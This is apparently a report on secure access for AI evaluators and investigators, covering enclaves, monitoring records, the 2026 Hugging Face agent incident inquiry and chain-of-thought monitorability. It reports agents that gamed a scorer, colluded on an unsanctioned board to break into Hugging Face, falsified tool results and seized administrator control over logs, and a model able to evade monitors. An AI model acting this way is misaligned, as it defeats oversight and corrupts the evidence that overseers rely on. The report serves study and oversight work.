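An enclave also fails if its secrets leave the chip, because an attacker could then forge reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well existing implementations resist attack and that evaluators might need new chips. If the enclave is in the developer's data centre, the developer has the best opportunity to tamper with it, so the evaluator's secrets are probably at greater risk than the developer's.

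### The enclave trials of 2024 and 2026

The first trial, in 2024, used a public model and public data. The UK's AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran GPT-2 in an enclave on five rows of a biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours, and the main aim was to see whether a government body and a company could share control over it. Each party could approve or refuse every computation.

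In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which each side had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test, on harmful content specific to Singapore.

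Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Google's software for running the model used proprietary components that would have been too difficult to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's fingerprint by rebuilding it, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

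That last weakness seems the most serious. In this trial Google owned both the cloud and the model, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to cheat and have little reason to do so. AVERI was better protected than it would have been using an ordinary API, but it had to trust Google more than it would have had to trust a neutral host. A later trial could reduce this problem by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

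The trial also covered only prompts and outputs, on a small model that fits on one chip. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. In their experience, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the hardware. They next aim to use a cluster of many machines, which a frontier model would need.

### Reading internals through a controlled exit

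Many of the experiments described earlier need activations, which the 2026 trial didn't provide. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes an architecture that would provide them. The model runs inside confidential-computing hardware (enclaves and related protections). An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator a standard set of analytical signals without revealing the raw weights. All results leave through a controlled exit meant to limit how much an evaluator could extract. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, each with a different distribution of trust.

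The paper's central claim is that an evaluator can examine a model's internal computation while the risk of extraction stays bounded. This requires hardware that keeps the data inside it confidential, an interface that exposes only the intended signals, and a system that lets information leave only through the designated exit. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production. The interface is still a design that needs to be implemented and tested, and the paper proposes a pilot facility to do this.

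Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has a similar design that shows what the signals might include. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists capturing activations, steering, computing gradients for the input, and tracking which of a model's specialised sub-networks handle each token. Alejandro Tlaie led the work; he and Farrell had argued in 2025 for outside evaluations that go deeper than prompts and outputs.

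The simplest way to bound extraction is to count bits. Let W be the weights and Y everything that leaves the enclave. If the exit releases at most B bits in total, then

I(W; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ B

Here H(Y) is the amount of information in the output, and I(W; Y) is the part that concerns the weights. The evaluator can't learn more about the weights than the total information released.

This helps when the output is much smaller than the model. In the earlier illustrative figures, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, and probe scores for a thousand long transcripts take up 400 MB. Even if every bit of those scores secretly encoded the weights, the evaluator would leave with only 0.02% of the model. Raw activations from a single layer for the same transcripts would take up 3.3 TB, which is more than the model itself, so the bound would not rule out the evaluator leaving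 with all the weights.

A limit on volume also doesn't protect small secrets. The model's width fits in two bytes, and a prompt that defeats its safeguards may fit in a paragraph. Allowances can add up if an evaluator gets a new one for every checkpoint or two evaluators combine their results. Information could also escape through channels the limit doesn't cover, such as the time each request takes. A developer would therefore need rules about what kinds of results may leave, and a cap across the whole project.

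Nobody appears to have run the complete architecture on a closed frontier model. In the closest test, Pour Demain ran AISI's vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave using eight chips. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, the enclave made this work take 33.4% longer. Most of the delay came from traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, which the enclave has to encrypt. Because the tool can't work while the chips replay recorded operations, the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token instead of one.

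The 33.4% figure covers only the cost of adding the enclave, and reading activations was already slow without it. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for another model, which they do not name:

| Setup | Time without enclave | Time with enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Reading activations with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

Reading activations in the enclave took nearly five times as long as ordinary serving outside it, mostly because of how the tool ran the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers researchers want to read.

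Enclaves can slow a model down more than NVIDIA's figure suggests, even when nobody reads activations. Phala, another company in the field, reports that generating text on newer B300 chips was 13% to 22% slower for ordinary models and up to 25% slower for models with specialised sub-networks. The relative slowdown seems to be growing because the chips are getting faster while the encrypted connection isn't keeping up.

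These costs are probably acceptable for an evaluation. In the earlier example, 16 chips for four weeks cost about $32,000, so a third more time would add less than $11,000. The larger problem is that developers have put in place less than is technically possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also identifies this gap as a problem. In autumn 2026, OpenMined was still describing a European pilot with an evaluator and a frontier developer as the natural next step.

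### Protecting the evaluator's side

Evaluators also need protection from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access have focused on the developer's secrets, and that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust if evaluators lack privacy. Evaluators are mainly concerned about whether the developer can see the test questions and whether the model they tested is the one customers will use.

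A developer that sees an evaluator's questions can train on them, perhaps by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of the 31 models it examined. Developers usually address this by promising not to keep the evaluator's data. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company has offered this "where needed". The evaluator can't verify that such a promise is kept. With an enclave, the evaluator can check, before sending the questions, that the approved software cannot store them or pass them on.

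A cryptographic commitment solves a smaller problem, which is proving later that nobody changed the test. Before the evaluation, the evaluator combines the test x with a long random number r and publishes the hash:

c = hash(x, r)

The published value reveals practically nothing about the questions. Later, the evaluator can show x and r to a judge, who recomputes the hash. If the evaluator had changed a single question after seeing the answers, the hash would not match the published value. A commitment doesn't keep the questions secret while the model is answering them, though, so it can't replace an enclave.

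A developer can also commit to a set of weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the related idea of signed proof in a three-step protocol. First, the developer and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data into an enclave, which then runs the benchmarks. Finally, the results go into a public registry with a cryptographic attestation, so that users can check whether they are dealing with the audited model. The prototype uses Amazon's enclaves.

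For the final check to work, the service that customers use also has to prove which model it is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how a commercial AI service can use confidential computing to protect customers' data, the model's weights or both. If such a service also attested to the fingerprint of its weights, an evaluator could compare that fingerprint with the one from the test.

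The match would have to be exact. Compressing the weights to save money would change the fingerprint, even if the model behaved almost identically. Identical weights can also behave differently if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the filters change, so the attestation should cover the whole configuration.

Without enclaves, evaluators have weaker options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an auditor could send queries through a developer employee's account, so that the system treats them like any others, and watch for changes in the answers over time. This might reveal that the developer had swapped the model, but it couldn't prove that two models were identical. Because answers vary at random, the auditor would also need many samples to notice a small change.

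Other proposals would extend mutual privacy beyond a single test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could show that an evaluation ran on the right model while revealing only the result to each side. Combined with checks on the training process, it could also show that automated tests ran at regular intervals during training. *Auditor in a box* puts an open-source language model inside an enclave, where it carries out mutually agreed commands on private data. This could let an auditor get answers from confidential documents without a person reading them, but the auditor would have to rely on the language model's judgement, which attestation does not check.

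### The RUSI Access–Risk Matrix

A developer still has to decide which arrangement each request needs. Hurel and colleagues from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, developed a framework to make that decision more systematic. They drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 people involved included evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff of frontier developers, and some of them reviewed drafts in early 2026.

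The resulting Access–Risk Matrix rates kinds of access against kinds of security risk. These are some of its ratings:

| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs, logits and reasoning | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
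| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |

A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings do not estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. For instance, prompting is rated high for bypassing safeguards, but any paying customer can already send prompts, so admitting one more evaluator may hardly change the risk.

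The matrix also doesn't rate the risk that remains after a developer adds protections. A separate table lists these protections and who is responsible for them. The suggested protections against model theft are environments that don't allow exports, enclaves, session logs, and contract terms requiring evaluators to destroy data. For access that outlasts a project, the suggestions are credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for ending the evaluator's access.

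Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to the developer and make most procedures and all contract terms a joint responsibility. This seems fair, since only the developer can build an enclave or a restricted interface around its own model. But it also means evaluators can't make deeper access safe just by improving their own security. If a developer refuses access because no secure environment exists, the developer is usually the one that would have to build it.

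The framework is most useful as a checklist that can help a developer break a vague objection to "white-box access" into specific risks and choose a protection for each. It is less useful for deciding whether an evaluation's benefits justify the remaining risk, because it measures neither.

### Security that evaluators must show

An enclave cannot protect information that evaluators are meant to take away, such as a list of unfixed weaknesses, so developers have good reason to ask how evaluators protect their own systems. METR has published a fairly detailed account of the security measures it had in place in February 2026.

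METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or read its outputs, and they use a private copy of METR's code. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries shown on meeting-room displays, or prediction-market bets on subjects about which the bettor may have inside knowledge.

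The technical measures include logins that require the FIDO2 security standard, a list of approved devices and programs, and central logs that trigger alerts. Alerts still unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior or better placed to handle them. METR runs security tests and audits at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has assessed the design of its controls at one point in time.

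METR had these measures in place before its two security incidents in spring 2026, although controls on its own computers may not have covered the personal server where the first incident began. A certificate and a list of controls are useful evidence, but a developer should also ask what happens on equipment those controls don't cover, and whether anyone checks that sensitive data is kept where the policy requires.

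OpenAI's published conditions from November 2025 are less specific. By default, outside testers get models and information intended for release. They can get deeper access, such as a model without refusals, when an evaluation requires it, subject to "strict security measures" that OpenAI says it keeps updating. The contract excerpts it published require testers to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect confidential information, including the outputs of unreleased models, but do not name particular controls. A tester would need more detailed terms to know in advance whether its systems were secure enough.

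OpenAI has also restricted which tools testers may use. For example, it temporarily limited how AISI could process hidden reasoning. Running the tester's preferred analysis model in an enclave might protect the reasoning without such a restriction, but OpenAI would need to be able to verify the software, and the tester would need permission to run the model there.

Security requirements can also limit who can do this work. METR can employ a security lead and pay for regular audits, while a small university group may struggle to do either. If such a group works only on the developer's machines or through an enclave, it never holds the weights and needs to store much less sensitive material. The developer could then reasonably ask for less security at the university and concentrate on protecting the findings.

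## Access to monitoring records and incident evidence

Enclaves and restricted interfaces let researchers run new experiments on a model, but an investigator needs records to find out what an agent did last month. No experiment can replace a log that the developer deleted or never made. Most records are text, so they are easier to read than activations. But they may contain customers' conversations or research secrets, and an agent can leave misleading entries in them.

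### What the records contain

Several systems record a single agent run. In the earlier example of the agent that an engineer asked to free up disk space, the software serving the model can log the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The program that runs the agent's tools logs each command and the reply. The test server and the network keep their own logs, and monitors store their alerts. The overlap helps when one source is missing or wrong. If the agent deletes the server's audit logs, for example, the logged command may be the only evidence that it did so.

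Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations disappear first. The full text given to the model, including any documents that software fetched for it, usually disappears when the request ends unless the server logs it. Saved logs last as long as somebody keeps them. Weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them, so whoever first notices the harm often has trouble finding its cause.

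Lost activations can be recomputed, though, by running the complete transcript through the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. A developer that keeps the exact text and the checkpoint doesn't have to store the much bulkier activations. An investigator can read the text to learn what the agent wrote and did, then replay a suspicious passage with a probe attached to look for something it didn't write.

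Storing text costs little, so how long a developer keeps it depends mostly on law and policy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 19 requires those logs to be kept for at least six months. An agent that a developer runs only for its own research probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Deleting customers' conversations early helps protect their privacy, but it can also destroy evidence. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI traces related behaviour back to 8 May, about ten weeks before it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. If it had deleted such logs after 30 days, it would have lost the records of the earliest behaviour.

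Dehghantanha and Homayoun also classify investigators by what they can access. Their white-box investigator has the weights and training data, the grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and tool records, and the black-box investigator has only inputs and outputs. (The grey-box row by Charnock and colleagues includes some activations but no logs.) Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the invented example of an AI assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can check whether its own documents and policy filters caused the problem, and reaches a finding with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the behaviour was harmful but can't isolate the cause, and by then the developer has updated the model.

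Real cases would be less clear. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce. The developer also has the most to lose from the answer. They propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it, so that a regulator can check more for itself.

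### Customers, internal agents and test runs

The obstacles to sharing a record depend on whose activity it covers. Customer traffic contains other people's confidential information, which a developer can't release on its own authority. Business customers may have contracts that restrict the use of their data, and a single conversation can identify a person even if it doesn't name them.

Records of a developer's internal agents contain the company's own code, plans and staff requests. The developer can choose to share these records, although they can reveal a great deal about an unreleased product. Four developers did so to some extent for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

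Training and test runs usually involve no customers, so privacy is a much smaller problem. The main concern is protecting research secrets, since a transcript can reveal which tasks a developer trains on and how much computation it allows for each. But these runs can be the most dangerous to leave unwatched, because developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI's technical report states that the models in the Hugging Face incident ran without the safeguards and automatic review OpenAI uses in production, and that its production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

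On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led to a deeper investigation, repairs and a short suspension of cyber tests, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the messages mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in followed within days. More logging alone would not have fixed this, because the people who decided what to do already had part of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of the reasoning and tool use of agents in training.

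### What an outside investigation needs

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR published its framework for outside investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones.

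Some of METR's questions are about the event itself, such as which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another. Investigators can answer many of these from complete transcripts. METR also asks whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. Investigators can't determine that from transcripts of the original event, so they have to run the same models in similar situations and vary the conditions.

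The remaining questions are about the cause. Investigators would look for training runs that rewarded the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. They could have a language model search the training data for similar incidents and count them. A stronger test, called an ablation, would be to retrain a model without some of that data and see whether the behaviour becomes less common. This could be very expensive on a frontier model.

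METR also asks for interviews with staff, who can explain how a dataset was created or why nobody acted on an alert. It acknowledges that the full programme could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI soon used part of this framework. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced an outside assessment of the models' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It had already brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models did on its own network and Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of the behavioural assessment and describes its terms in unusual detail.

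| What METR's framework calls for | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| All the models involved, to run in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents. No access to the research model that ran nearly all the others |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and a copy of the agents' main message board. No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
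| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None |
| Ablations | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The inquiry could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

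For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection could easily miss agents that had behaved differently, so the investigators checked its coverage by taking random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

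For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and probably identified the agents that wrote six more. By the usual statistical formula, 99 matches in 100 are compatible with a true share as low as about 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of board activity. The test takes little effort, and an outsider can use it wherever two records of the same events exist. Without it, the investigators might have relied on a third of the evidence without knowing how much was missing.

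With the larger set, the investigators could answer most of their seven questions. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. The Decoder's July article had said the goal was to steal test solutions, but the reasoning led Wijk and colleagues to conclude that the agents' main goal was probably to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had traces of about 17,600 actions on its side, but not the reasoning behind them.

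The test itself contributed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the way the instructions require, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the investigators couldn't establish why these models cheated so persistently or cooperated so readily. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests. The agreed scope didn't allow the investigators to pursue this obvious lead.

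They also could not run the main model. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and cut off its own researchers' access too. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented anyone from reproducing the behaviour or replaying the transcripts to read the activations. The model presumably still exists in encrypted form, so a later inquiry could study it on isolated machines if OpenAI agreed.

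### Evidence that agents can alter

The agents had tried to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of transcripts, all in small experiments that were easy to spot. They found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten earlier entries, but they couldn't rule it out. The copy of the message board may also contain altered messages, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control over the system that stored them. The investigators had no transcripts from the days when the agents gained that control.

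The investigators' records also have a gap before the main events. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of the messaging service on 6 July had erased the earlier messages. Its technical report says that it preserved the old system's storage. Both statements can be true if only the live service lost the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, which OpenAI provided at their request. For the rest of that period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

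In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. To do this, a developer could copy each log entry, along with a hash that would expose any later change, to a separate system that agents can't reach. Outside testers found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems, which is another reason to take such precautions.

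### Reading a thousand long transcripts

Even complete records may be too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 3.9 billion tokens, or nearly a century of full-time reading for one person. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Under the same assumption, the higher limit would cut the minimum time for one full pass from 98 minutes to about 10. Safety filters interfered with the analysis at first because the transcripts were about hacking, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them.

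The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. It had taken part in the incident itself, and Wijk and colleagues aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated model would have been a useful check. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines could do this without sending raw reasoning to a competitor.

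Working on OpenAI's premises created a smaller problem, because the investigators did much of their writing elsewhere and couldn't look things up there. In one footnote, they say they were unsure which agent had given an order because they had added the anecdote after leaving.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but had agreed to let the investigators describe the high-level scope and terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

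The investigators took no payment apart from the credits and stand by their conclusions. They also admit that worry about whether developers would invite outsiders next time influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions. That worry is a weakness in any inquiry that depends on an invitation. Still, OpenAI twice invited them back when they reported gaps, and the additional data greatly improved the result.

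### Studying conversations without reading them

For customer traffic, a developer can let researchers ask questions about conversations without showing them the text. Anthropic (2026) tried this with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), works in several steps:

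1. The researchers write questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back.
2. Claude reads each sampled conversation on Anthropic's servers and answers the questions.
3. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open-ended ones. Claude then writes a description of each group.
4. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
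5. Anthropic's staff review the remaining descriptions, and the researchers receive these with the counts.

Anthropic says its own employees can't read raw conversations through the tool either. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the pilot left out data from Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample of coding sessions came only from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The results therefore provide little evidence about how companies use Claude, or about agents that customers build through the API.

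Anthropic could review the studies for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its usage rules, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended groups in each study and explained why each time. It also withheld one question from Oxford's results because the question's wording had probably produced misleading groups. Anthropic generally shared descriptions of misuse but not of how users got around safeguards, so a researcher studying jailbreaks would miss some of the most relevant material.

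To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the data it planned to publish. The team couldn't identify any user, but it did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had picked up distinctive wording, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size. Readers can also work out small groups by subtraction. If a table shows that 70 of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29 had medium, the remaining one must have had high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy failure only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

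### What the totals can answer

Researchers can use totals to study common behaviour. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of conversations, contrary to earlier research suggesting that they mostly kept such work for themselves. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer, although totals can't show which caused the other.

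METR's sample covered periods before and after a model release, so it could compare the two periods. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. The calculation relies on Claude's guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI. METR checked these guesses against known times from an earlier study and found a correlation, which is encouraging. But guesses that were all double the true times would correlate just as well, so the comparison between models is probably more reliable than estimates of the hours saved.

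Totals are much weaker evidence about rare misconduct. Suppose agents hid what they had done in 25 of 250,000 conversations. Even if Claude flagged all 25, wrongly flagging 1% of the rest would add about 2,500 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct. An investigator with transcripts could read the flagged conversations and discard the errors, but a researcher with only the total could not. The tool might also omit the real cases if they formed too small a group.

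If researchers ask Claude to criticise its behaviour in every conversation, it will report a fault in each one, even where none exists, so Anthropic advises them to include an option such as "nothing notable". It also warns that the descriptions tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic's earlier validation found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description, but that test covered topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. Anthropic strongly advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how often a harm occurs.

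The pilot's researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A small sample of Claude conversations from users who had agreed to let researchers read them would probably be a better test.

Researchers also can't follow one user or agent over time, because each study draws a separate random sample and returns only totals. They therefore can't use the tool for most of an incident investigation. For example, nobody could have used it to reconstruct the order of events in the Hugging Face attack or find out why a particular agent joined it.

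### When the reasoning is harder to read

The Hugging Face inquiry depended on raw reasoning to explain what the agents were trying to do. Explaining this may be harder with newer models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning.

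In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But a better-behaved model can still be harder to investigate, because its transcripts may contain fewer clues about the cases where it does misbehave.

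Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. Some safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

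Commands and network logs would still show what such a model did. To investigate why, an outsider would need to run it again under different conditions and read its activations. These can sometimes reveal things the model doesn't write down, such as a recognition that it is being tested. To allow this, a developer has to preserve the checkpoint along with the logs and give investigators a secure place to run it.

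## Permissions for a developer's own safety researchers

A developer's own safety researchers need permission to open a preserved checkpoint or its logs, even though they seem best placed to study them. The developer grants each permission separately. One researcher might be allowed to send prompts to an unreleased model but not copy its weights, while another might be allowed to read activations on a research server but not customers' conversations. The developer divides access this way because any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's login, could leak its secrets.

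### The usual controls

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines the five security levels in common use. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a level 1 system can stop amateurs, level 3 deals with criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in May 2026, tries to turn level 5 into concrete requirements.

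Five controls on staff come up most often:

| Control | How it works | What it costs safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know groups | Only people on a project's list can open its files | They often can't tell in advance whose files will matter |
| Approval by a second person | One employee asks to read or copy the weights, and another must agree | New experiments wait for an approver |
| Hardened interface | Staff send requests to a service that holds the weights and offers no way to copy them | They can measure only what the service supports |
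| Limits on outgoing data | The cluster releases only so many bytes a day | Activations take up far more space than text |
| Query logging | A separate system records who asked for what | Staff may hesitate to look into a sensitive problem |

Some simple arithmetic shows why security teams like the first two. Suppose 50 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is

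1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If copying the weights takes two people, a theft requires two thieves in the group of 50 in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. Cutting the group to 10 without requiring a second approver would lower the chance of a theft to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that thieves act independently and that approvers read what they approve. If a spy can trick a busy colleague into approving a copy, one thief is enough. The calculation still helps explain why RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people with access to weights, run insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

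OpenAI has published more about containing its models than about restricting its staff. After the Hugging Face incident, it began to require stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also cut riskier work off from the internet. These rules can affect safety researchers. For example, if they use an AI analyst to read transcripts from a hacking agent, the analyst is processing a model's output, so the incident review might have to run inside a sandbox.

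### Where the controls get in the way

Limits on outgoing data are hardest on interpretability. Suppose a developer wants a thief to need a full year to copy the 2 TB of weights in the earlier illustrative model:

2,000 GB ÷ 365 days ≈ 5.5 GB per day

At that rate, exporting one long transcript's activations from every layer (330 GB) would take 60 days, and exporting them from one layer would take about 14 hours. Probe scores for the same transcript would take seconds. Everyone who exports data from the cluster would share the allowance.

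An employee can avoid the limit by doing the analysis inside the cluster, but restrictions on what code can run there may then get in the way. The SL5 standard requires all code that runs alongside the weights, including interpretability tools, to be tested and signed first. This rule suits software that changes once a month better than it suits research scripts, which someone investigating an odd result might change a dozen times in an afternoon.

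Need-to-know groups are a bigger problem for incident reviews, because evidence of the cause may be in another team's records. For example, a reviewer who could read only the July test's logs could not have traced the Hugging Face agents' behaviour back to May.

### Weights are easier to lock up than ideas

Ideas about how to build a model are harder to contain than weights, which are files that a developer can keep on a few guarded machines. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to such ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they exist in code, documents, chats and people's heads, and that some could be explained in a short conversation. They are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

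The report identifies 44 ways an idea could leak. Participating experts rated personnel and process weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their defence mainly on compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Their first two security levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and separate networks. The top two might require isolated, shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

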